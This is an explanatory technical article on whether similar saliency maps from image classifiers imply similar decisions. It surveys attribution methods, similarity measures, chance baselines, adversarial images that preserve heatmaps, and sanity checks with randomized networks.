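# Saliency Maps as Evidence About Model Reasoning: When Similar Heatmaps Do Not Mean Similar Decisions

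## What does a saliency map show, and how are two maps compared?

A saliency map, or heatmap, marks the parts of an input that an explanation method rates as important for a model's output. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that turns pixels into a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "bicycle". Such a network has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it chose a label just by reading them. A map lays colour over the photograph, often red where the importance is high, so a person can check whether the red falls on the bicycle or on the road behind it.

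People also use maps to compare models. For example, an engineer may shrink a network by quantization, which stores its weights in fewer bits. If accuracy barely changes, the engineer may want to know whether the smaller network still reaches its labels in the same way. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, computed maps for five networks before and after quantization and measured how similar the maps were. They concluded that quantization can substantially alter how a model arrives at its decisions while largely preserving its accuracy. Whether maps can support such a conclusion depends on how a map is computed and what a similarity score between two maps measures.

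### The four ingredients of a map

A map has four ingredients:

M = Φ(f, x, c)

Here f is the model, x is the input, and c is the target class, the label whose score the map explains. The attribution method Φ uses f, x and c to assign one number to each part of the input. Changing any of the four can change the map.

The target class, c, is the easiest ingredient to overlook. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows two maps for the same network and the same photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog. If two networks label a photograph differently and each map explains its own network's label, the maps differ in both network and target class, so a low similarity may come from the change of class alone. Using the same c for both networks removes this ambiguity. Some methods hardly respond to c.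 For example, guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog.

Φ has its own settings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a prediction is one number while a map has as many unknowns as the input has features, so infinitely many maps would fit. Every method uses assumptions to narrow down the possible maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort these assumptions into five choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare against, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as neighbours, and which quantity to pass back through the layers. Two maps made with the same named method but different references come from different Φ.

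### How six methods compute the scores

Let S(x) stand for the score that the network gives to class c on input x. The earliest gradient-based maps use the rate at which S changes when one nudges a pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, and approximated the deep network near the given image by such a model. The weight of pixel i is then a derivative, and the map keeps its size:

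Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, they took the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that counts towards "cat" looks the same as one that counts against it.

A gradient also describes the score only very close to x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem with a one-variable network, S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map assigns no importance to the network's only input.

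Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ (for photographs, typically a black image) to x:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score. In general, the values of the map sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

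Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of small grids, the feature maps Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over the Z cells of each grid to obtain a weight for it, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

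The final ReLU sets regions that count against the class to zero, the same value as regions that have no effect. In VGG and AlexNet, two older classifiers, the grid is 14 by 14 cells, and software interpolates it to the size of the photograph. A map of 224 by 224 pixels therefore displays 50,176 values computed from only 196. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a map this coarse locates the cat but does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat".

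Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, unit i inherits part of the relevance R of each unit k that it feeds, in proportion to its contribution to k:

R(i←k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

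where a is a unit's activation and w the weight of a connection. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. Positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. The denominator can come close to zero, and practical versions add a small constant to it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several procedures can satisfy, which makes it a family of methods.

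Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP can return different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because its layer-by-layer steps do not obey the chain rule, which prevents this problem for true gradients. Sarpong and Commey say the standard LRP rules avoid the problem too, but only on specific families of architecture. On either account, two models' LRP maps might differ only because the models implement the same function differently.

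LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's interior. They switch parts of the input off and record what happens to the score. For LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the photograph into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and generate many copies with random selections of patches in grey. They run the network on every copy and fit a linear model g, with one coefficient per patch, that minimises

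Σ π(z) × (S(z) − g(z′))²

S is the class probability, z is an altered copy of the image, z′ lists the patches left on, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A penalty or cap limits the number of patches in the explanation. The coefficients form the map, with every pixel in a patch assigned that patch's coefficient.

A second run of LIME draws different copies of the photograph and can return a different map for the same network. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook. The difference between repeated runs on the same model and input is the noise floor. If two networks' maps differ by no more than the noise floor, the difference is not evidence that the networks differ.

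Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's heuristic weighting with one from game theory. In SHAP, a feature's value is the average change in the score on adding that feature, taken over every order in which one could add all m features:

φᵢ = Σ_T (|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!) × (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T))

The sum runs over all subsets T that leave out feature i, and v(T) is the expected score when only the features in T are known. There are 2ᵐ subsets in all, so software usually samples them or estimates the values with a weighted regression that Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP.

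Changing only Φ can change the attributions a great deal, even when neither result is a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, while Shapley averaging splits it equally between x₁ and x₂.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Rabbi and colleagues use three measures. Let a and b be two maps of the same image, with values aᵢ and bᵢ at pixel i and means ā and b̄. Pearson correlation is

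r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Multiplying one map by ten, or adding a constant to it, does not change r. The measure therefore does not depend on how strongly a network responds or on where zero lies. For example, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (−3, −2, −1) correlate perfectly, although every part of the input supports the class in the first map and opposes it in the second.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) estimates how alike two pictures look to a human viewer:

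SSIM = (2āb̄ + C₁)(2cov(a, b) + C₂) / ((ā² + b̄² + C₁)(var(a) + var(b) + C₂))

Software normally computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. SSIM does respond to overall strength and contrast, unless the analyst first rescales both maps to a common range, which removes information about scale here too. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the denominator from being zero. Where both maps are blank, every other term is zero, so the constants make the formula give exactly 1. Two Grad-CAM maps that are zero over most of a photograph can therefore have a high SSIM because of their empty areas.

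Top-k IoU (intersection over union) keeps the highest-scoring k% of pixels in each map as masks A and B and computes |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Rabbi and colleagues set k to 20. The measure discards the ranking inside the masks and everything in the other 80% of the image, which is usually where strong negative evidence falls. Ranking pixels by absolute value would include that evidence, but the masks would not distinguish it from positive evidence.

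### What unrelated maps score

Unrelated maps typically have an IoU above 0 because their masks overlap by chance. If two masks each cover a random 20% of the pixels, they overlap on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the image and together cover 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%, which gives an IoU of 4/36, or about 0.11. For masks that each cover a share p of the image, the chance level is p/(2 − p). At k = 10 it falls to about 0.05, so scores at different k can't be compared directly. An IoU well below chance means that the masks tend to cover different pixels. Rabbi and colleagues interpret IoU values near 0 as a sign that quantization has moved the salient region. In their LIME results for EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, the average IoU between the original and the quantized version was 0.143 at 8 bits and 0.128 at 4 bits, just above the level for random pixels.

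Real maps have an IoU above 0.11 for reasons unrelated to shared reasoning. One is that photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. Suppose two maps scatter their top pixels at random, but only within the central half of the image. Each mask then fills 40% of that half. The masks overlap on 8% of the whole image and together cover 32%, so the IoU rises to 0.25. Maps from competent classifiers also tend to land on the object itself. Simonyan and colleagues expected this and used their maps to locate objects. Two networks' maps can therefore highlight the same cat even if one network depends on its ears and the other on its stripes.

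Coarse maps add to the effect. If an image is divided into five equal blocks and each map picks one whole block at random, the picks coincide one time in five. The IoU is then 1, and otherwise it is 0, so the average is 0.2, nearly double the figure for randomly scattered pixels. Enlarged Grad-CAM grids behave somewhat like this because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. LIME's patches do too, and when both networks' maps use the same segmentation, the patch outlines match because they come from the photograph. Correlations between independent maps average r = 0 over many images, but smooth maps contain so few independent values that the correlation for a single pair can be far from 0.

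A better baseline comes from maps that should share no reasoning. Comparing the original map with one from an unrelated network, such as one with random weights, for the same photograph, class and method measures how much similarity the photograph and method alone produce. That similarity can be large. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which guided backpropagation gave visually similar maps after researchers replaced a network's weights with random values. Comparing the original map with the same network's maps for other photographs measures only the similarity due to central placement and smoothness. Re-running the method on the unchanged network shows the highest similarity to expect. For example, if two networks' maps have an IoU of 0.45, while unrelated networks reach 0.40 and re-runs reach 0.90, there is little sign that the two networks share anything beyond the photograph. If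 unrelated networks reached only 0.12 and re-runs 0.47, the same 0.45 would be about as high as the method allows.

### Four kinds of agreement

Equal accuracy is the weakest sense in which people call two models alike. Two binary classifiers can each be 90% accurate on the same 1,000 images. They agree on all 1,000 if they misclassify the same 100 images, but on only 800 if they have no errors in common.

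Prediction agreement is the share of inputs to which both models give the same label. It is a stricter standard than accuracy, but it covers only tested inputs and does not measure what a label depends on. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) separate the "What" of a problem, the prediction, from the "How", the cues behind it. Their example is a car classifier, which might use the body of the car or the highway in the background. If every car in the test set is on a highway and nothing else is, a model that uses the car body and one that uses the highway could give the same label to every image, but they would disagree about a car in a garage.

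High accuracy can hide dependence on the wrong cue in practice as well. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

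Two saliency maps are similar when they agree for a chosen Φ, x and c. Similar reasoning here means that two models' outputs depend on the input in the same way, including how they would change if someone removed the highway or deleted the word "Posting". A map reduces this dependence to one score per pixel or patch, so models that depend on the input in different ways can produce the same scores. Similar reasoning in this sense does not imply similar internal mechanisms, since networks with different weights can compute the same function.

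People who compare heatmaps make three inferences between these levels. The first is from similar maps to similar decisions, as when someone approves a quantized network because its heatmaps still match the original's. The second is from different maps to different reasoning. Rabbi and colleagues, for example, infer a disrupted decision process from low LIME similarity. The third is from the same predictions to the same reasons, the assumption that Rabbi and colleagues set out to challenge. Two models that produce matching maps but assign different labels are a sufficient counterexample to the first inference.

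## Can the same heatmap accompany different decisions?

Two models can have identical heatmaps and make opposite decisions. Three input features are enough to show this. Take two linear classifiers that answer "yes" when their score is positive:

S_A(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0x₃ − 2

S_B(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0x₃ − 4

Models A and B share the weights (2, 1, 0) and differ only in the bias, the constant term. At x = (1, 1, 1), A scores +1 and B scores −1, so A outputs yes and B outputs no.

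The gradient of both scores is (2, 1, 0), because adding a constant doesn't change a gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same values, since every input value is 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0, 0) also gives (2, 1, 0). These values sum to 3 for both scores, as completeness requires, because A rises from −2 to +1 and B from −4 to −1. The map accounts for the rise, but the answer also depends on the starting score. Pearson correlation, SSIM and IoU would all give the two maps a perfect score for similarity.

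The same change to the input can also affect the two classifiers' decisions differently. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers both scores by 2, which changes A's answer from yes to no but leaves B's unchanged.

The match depends on explaining the same score for both classifiers. If each map explains its own classifier's answer, B's map explains "no", whose score is −S_B, so it becomes (−2, −1, 0). The signed maps are then opposites, while maps of absolute gradients, which Simonyan and colleagues used, remain identical. With LRP, the result depends on how the rule handles the bias. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives (⅔, ⅓, 0) for A and (−⅔, −⅓, 0) for B, while including it gives (2, 1, 0) for both.

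Two classifiers with many labels can also produce the same map but different decisions, because a map explains only one label's score and the decision depends on which score is highest. Suppose two networks compute the same "cat" score for every image, so integrated gradients gives them identical maps for "cat". If a photograph scores 5 for "cat" in both, but 3 for "dog" in one and 7 in the other, the first network labels it "cat" and the second labels it "dog". Quantization can change an input's label in this way, by slightly shifting two close scores relative to each other.

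### The same decision, reached differently

Two models can also produce matching maps and the same decision through different reasoning. For example, given two on/off features, an AND model outputs 1 only if both are on, while an OR model outputs 1 if at least one is on. When both features are on, both models output 1.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature on | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one feature on | 0 | 1 |
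| Output with both features on | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values with both on | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Interaction between the features | +1 | −1 |

With two features, Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added contributes 0 in AND and 1 in OR, while the second contributes 1 in AND and 0 in OR. Each feature comes first in one of the orders, so its average is 0.5 in both models. But switching one feature off changes AND's output to 0 and leaves OR's at 1.

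Integrated gradients does not distinguish AND from OR either. For their smooth versions, x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, it assigns 0.5 to each feature at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The plain gradient at (1, 1) does distinguish them, since it is (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. However, a reader could take the blank map for OR to mean that neither feature matters.

A heatmap has too few values to record such differences. For a photograph cut into 50 patches, the heatmap has 50 numbers, but recording the model's response to every combination of patches would take about 10¹⁵.

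Scoring pairs of features can recover some of the lost information. The interaction in the table is the output with both features on, minus the outputs with each one on alone, plus the output with neither on. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied such scores on datasets built from logical gates, where they could work out which inputs a correct decision needs. In their earlier experiments with this kind of data, no saliency method captured all the necessary information in every scenario, and many gave scores above zero to inputs that didn't affect the answer. They report that pair scores help distinguish logical relations. However, fifty patches have 1,225 pairs, and pair scores leave out effects that depend on three or more patches together.

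### Where the evidence is, and what the network does with it

The same region of a photograph can support different decisions, because a network could use its colour, texture or shape. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Her example gives two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the first explains the husky label no better than the second explains the flute label.

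Rudin grants that saliency maps can help find which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but she objects that researchers often show the map only for the correct label. Given a photo of a husky, a reader who sees only the map for "husky" may take it as evidence that the network recognises huskies. Yet the maps for all labels could be identical, even in a network that is always wrong.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, used a large sample of images to test how common the problem is. For each image, they computed maps for the network's two highest-scoring labels and measured how much the top 5% of pixels in each map overlapped. Two randomly placed masks of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, which corresponds to an IoU of one third. They call this threshold lenient. They tested five widely used Grad-CAM-type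 methods on four convolutional networks and two photograph datasets, and most of the methods failed to distinguish the labels.

Some overlap is reasonable. If the top two labels are both dog breeds, the dog's head may be evidence for each. But Williamson and colleagues also found nearly identical maps for unrelated labels. This seems to conflict with the example from Selvaraju and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM separated a cat and a dog in the same photograph. The results probably differ because the cat and the dog were in different places. When two labels are candidates for the same object, maps that show only location can't differ much.

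*CASE* removes evidence shared between classes before drawing the map. It takes the target class's gradient and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with the target. The resulting maps overlapped less between labels. Blanking out their highest-scoring pixels reduced the network's confidence about as much as with the other methods, so the gain in class sensitivity did not generally come from highlighting irrelevant pixels.

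If a saliency method's maps barely change with the target class, two networks that label a photograph differently can have matching maps, even when each map is computed for the label its own network chose. This problem is separate from insensitivity to the network's weights, which researchers test for with randomized networks.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which location is almost useless for telling decisions apart. A network estimated the ages of three people as 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, but the maps highlighted the eye region in all three photographs. The paper's more detailed analysis linked the first estimate to large irises and round eyes, the second to more visible eye whites and eyebrows, and the third to wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose.

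### Altered images that keep their heatmaps

Researchers have also deliberately changed a network's decision while preserving the map. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, aiming to make the network give each one a randomly chosen wrong label while the explanation method produced nearly the same map as before. They tested two networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169) and four quite different explanation methods, using 1,000 photographs that the networks had classified correctly.

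The network gave the chosen wrong label in 96–100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The average IoU between the original and new maps was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for one. The chance level of 0.11 for top-20% masks does not apply here, because Zhang and colleagues used their own cut-off to turn maps into masks. Ordinary altered images, made to change the label without regard to the map, provide a baseline instead. For two of the methods, the maps of these images had an average IoU of 0.21 and 0.29 with the original maps, compared with 0.65 and 0.93 for images made to preserve the maps.

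The result also held for a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, where the IoU exceeded 0.62 for every method. A doctor who used the heatmap to check the diagnosis would have found nothing unusual.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose both a wrong label and a patch of the photograph for the map to highlight. The network still gave the chosen label in 99–100% of cases. With class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, the new maps differed from the target maps by an average of 0.04 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the original maps by 0.50. The label and the map could therefore vary almost independently.

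Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is possible because each method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour. Their evidence is that an image made to preserve one method's map rarely preserved another's. For example, images made to preserve plain gradient maps changed the class activation maps by 0.24 on average, about as much as ordinary altered images did (0.22). Computing maps with a second method would therefore have exposed many of the altered images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this defence is incomplete, because someone could design an image to preserve several kinds of map at once.

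If two images share a baseline but get different scores, completeness requires their integrated gradients maps to differ, but the difference can be too small to see. If the network's score for a class differs by 0.9 between the images, the maps for that class must differ by at least 0.9 in total. Spread over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.00002 per pixel, which nobody could see. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound and say it may be too loose to prevent the attack. The bound also doesn't help in comparing two models. The classifiers A and B have different scores at the baseline as well as at the input, so their maps can be identical.

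These experiments show that similar maps can accompany different decisions. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because Zhang and colleagues had full access to each network and searched for such cases. The experiments also compared two images on one network, whereas an engineer checking a quantized model compares it with the original network on the same image.

Saliency maps can stay similar when a network's decision changes, even if no one has tried to keep them similar. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) altered bird photographs only to change the network's label. In one example, the network correctly labelled the original photograph a red-winged blackbird but labelled the altered one a red-faced cormorant, yet the two saliency maps looked quite similar. A separate model, trained to predict named attributes from the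 network's image features, gave the altered photograph a lower value for "orange wing" and a higher value for "red head". This indicates what changed in the features, but it does not prove that the classifier itself relied on wing or head colour.

Some training methods are designed to keep saliency maps stable when an image changes slightly. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region, so stability does not guarantee that a model uses the right features.

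### When heatmaps did expose a different strategy

The best case for comparing heatmaps is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that applies a linear classifier to statistics of small image patches. The two were almost equally good on photographs of horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain a horse above those that don't, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model.

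The network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in the years that researchers had used the dataset.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the older model labelled it "horse". The edits confirmed that the tag, which the heatmap had highlighted, changed the older model's decision.

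Examining maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method to sort them, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into tightly connected groups.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues in that analysis, a sign of well-separated groups, and have a person inspect those groups.

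SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the older model's horse photographs. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition, and two highlighted the source tag. The tag produced two groups because its position differs between portrait and landscape photographs. SpRAy sorts maps by their layout, so it can split one cue into two groups, and it could also put two strategies into one group if they use different properties of the same region.

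The method also found a problem in the neural network that people had missed when inspecting its heatmaps by eye. For some aeroplane photographs, the maps highlighted the border, where software had added padding to make the image square. The padding repeated the pixels at the edge, which in aeroplane photographs are mostly plain blue sky. Changing how the software filled the border strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used the border.

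These successes had two conditions in common, neither of which is guaranteed. The misleading cue was in a different place from the object, so a heatmap could separate them, and the researchers could remove, add or change the cue to check that it mattered.

The choice of heatmap method also mattered. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a network as it learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. After about 40 rounds of training, the network began to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall, an efficient way to score. When they ran every stage of the network on the same game frames, the LRP maps showed increasing relevance on the tunnel area as the strategy developed. Gradient maps of the same networks showed none there at any stage, so someone who relied on them would have missed the change.

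### Adding the missing "what"

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, tries to separate the properties that an ordinary map merges. It is based on LRP, but it sends relevance back only through chosen channels, the units of a layer that each respond to some pattern across the image. In a layer where the analyst has chosen a set of channels θ, the rule becomes

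R(i←k | θ) = R(k | θ) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ if k is in θ, and 0 otherwise.

The method produces a separate map for each channel, along with the channel's share of the decision. To find out what a channel stands for, it collects the images in which that channel was most relevant to the label, and a person looks for what those images have in common.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. The CRP analysis identified channels for a red spot, black eyes and dots. The most relevant feature was the dotted texture on the body.

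CRP can also show that a network uses the same evidence differently for different labels. Achtibat and colleagues examined several channels that all responded to buttons. For the label "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the pattern was almost the reverse. These are all claims about the network's internal mechanism and need separate checks.

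In one such check, on photographs of safes, the maps highlighted a watermark across the middle of an image, and CRP traced it to channels that responded to written characters. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and recorded the network's confidence. They concluded that the watermark helped but was not decisive, since the network could still recognise the safe by other features, which the relevance scores alone would not have shown. One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so the same channel can represent a misleading cue for one label and a legitimate one for another.

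Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether the extra information helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction, which they could get right half the time by guessing.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
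|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP gave the best results, but participants who used it still thought the border had an effect in more than a quarter of the cases where it had none. Participants who saw integrated gradients maps did little better than chance, yet reported the highest confidence, at about 77%.

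Concept names also depend on human judgement. Achtibat and colleagues describe labels such as "black eyes" as their subjective reading of the example images, and note that a network may spread one concept over several channels. This makes it hard to compare two separately trained networks, whose channels need not correspond. A quantized network keeps the original's layout, so an analyst could compare the two channel by channel, but would still have to check that each channel responds to the same thing after rounding.

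## How much does a heatmap reveal about the model behind it?

A heatmap can help compare two networks only if it depends on what the networks have learned. A picture can look convincing without meeting this condition. For example, an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the bird in a photograph as many heatmaps do, but it uses no network. Its map would therefore be the same for any two networks, however differently they classified the photograph.

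Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the output of some popular saliency methods closely resembles that of an edge detector. They devised two tests to find out which methods depend on the network.

### Replacing what the network has learned

The first test destroys the learned weights in stages:

1. Compute the map for a trained network and an image.
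2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A fully random network has learned nothing about birds, so if its map still matches the trained network's map, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned about them. A variant of this test randomizes a single layer and leaves the others unchanged.

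The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design on them. The network can only memorize these labels. In the experiments, it reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The test then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or small pictures of clothes. They ran the second test only on the smaller networks. Their main measure was Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it with both signed and absolute scores. For photographs they added SSIM and a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared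 real maps with random noise, and the average similarity was close to 0 on every measure.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
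| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the tests. Guided backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network.

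The results for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM depend on the similarity measure. For integrated gradients, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The other measures still showed some similarity, and a person could make out the bird after several stages of randomization. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed, probably because its maps have large blank areas.

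The guided backpropagation result needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. In their own experiments, the maps still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer. So the method ignores what the last layer has learned, but the claim that it ignores the whole network is too strong.

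The tests matter for comparing models because similar maps are evidence of similar decisions only if they are more likely when two networks decide alike than when they decide differently. Suppose a method gives similar maps for 95% of network pairs that decide alike, but also for 95% of pairs that decide differently. Finding similar maps is then no evidence of which kind of pair one has. If only 20% of the pairs that decide differently had similar maps, the same finding would favour similar decisions by almost five to one. When a method gives similar maps for trained and random networks, the similarity is no more informative than in the 95% case.

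However, a map that passes the tests by changing when training is wiped out may still not respond to a far smaller change, such as rounding the network's weights to 8 bits.

### Why an untrained network can give a plausible map

Different models can produce similar heatmaps partly because some methods copy the image into the map. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the model's weights. In a picture of a white digit on black, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores. If the digit covers 20% of the picture, the masks of the top 20% of pixels by absolute score will coincide for almost any two networks, giving an IoU of 1.

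Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images with large empty areas. Random weights do scramble the signs of the heatmap values, so the signed correlation, but not the absolute correlation, distinguished the random networks from the trained ones.

The design of the network contributes as well. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one such layer, which adds up the filter's positive responses:

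S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Here w is a filter of 3 by 3 weights and w ∗ x is the grid of its responses. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for those neighbouring positions where the response is positive. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the response is either positive everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, so the gradient differs from the gradient in the surrounding area and the edge stands out in the map, even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

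### Propagation rules that ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods are insensitive to the last layers, including popular versions of LRP. One of these, the z⁺ rule, passes back only positive contributions:

R(i←k) = R(k) × (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁺

where the ⁺ sign replaces negative numbers with zero. For each layer, the rule amounts to multiplying a list of relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries.

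Suppose, for example, that a model has many layers of two units each, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that lower layer. All the relevance starts on the first unit in the top layer for the label "cat" and on the second for "dog".

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
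| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After three layers the two labels have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form C = cγᵀ. Multiplying it by any starting relevance v gives

Cv = (γᵀv)c

The term in brackets is a single number, so the starting relevance sets only the strength and sign of the map, and c sets its pattern. But the choice of label enters through the starting relevance, and the backward pass starts with the last layers, which largely determine the label.

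A test of the theory used 200 images and three networks. For the methods with this problem, the map for the correct label and the map for a randomly chosen label had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. Versions of LRP that also pass back some negative relevance still converged at their most common settings.

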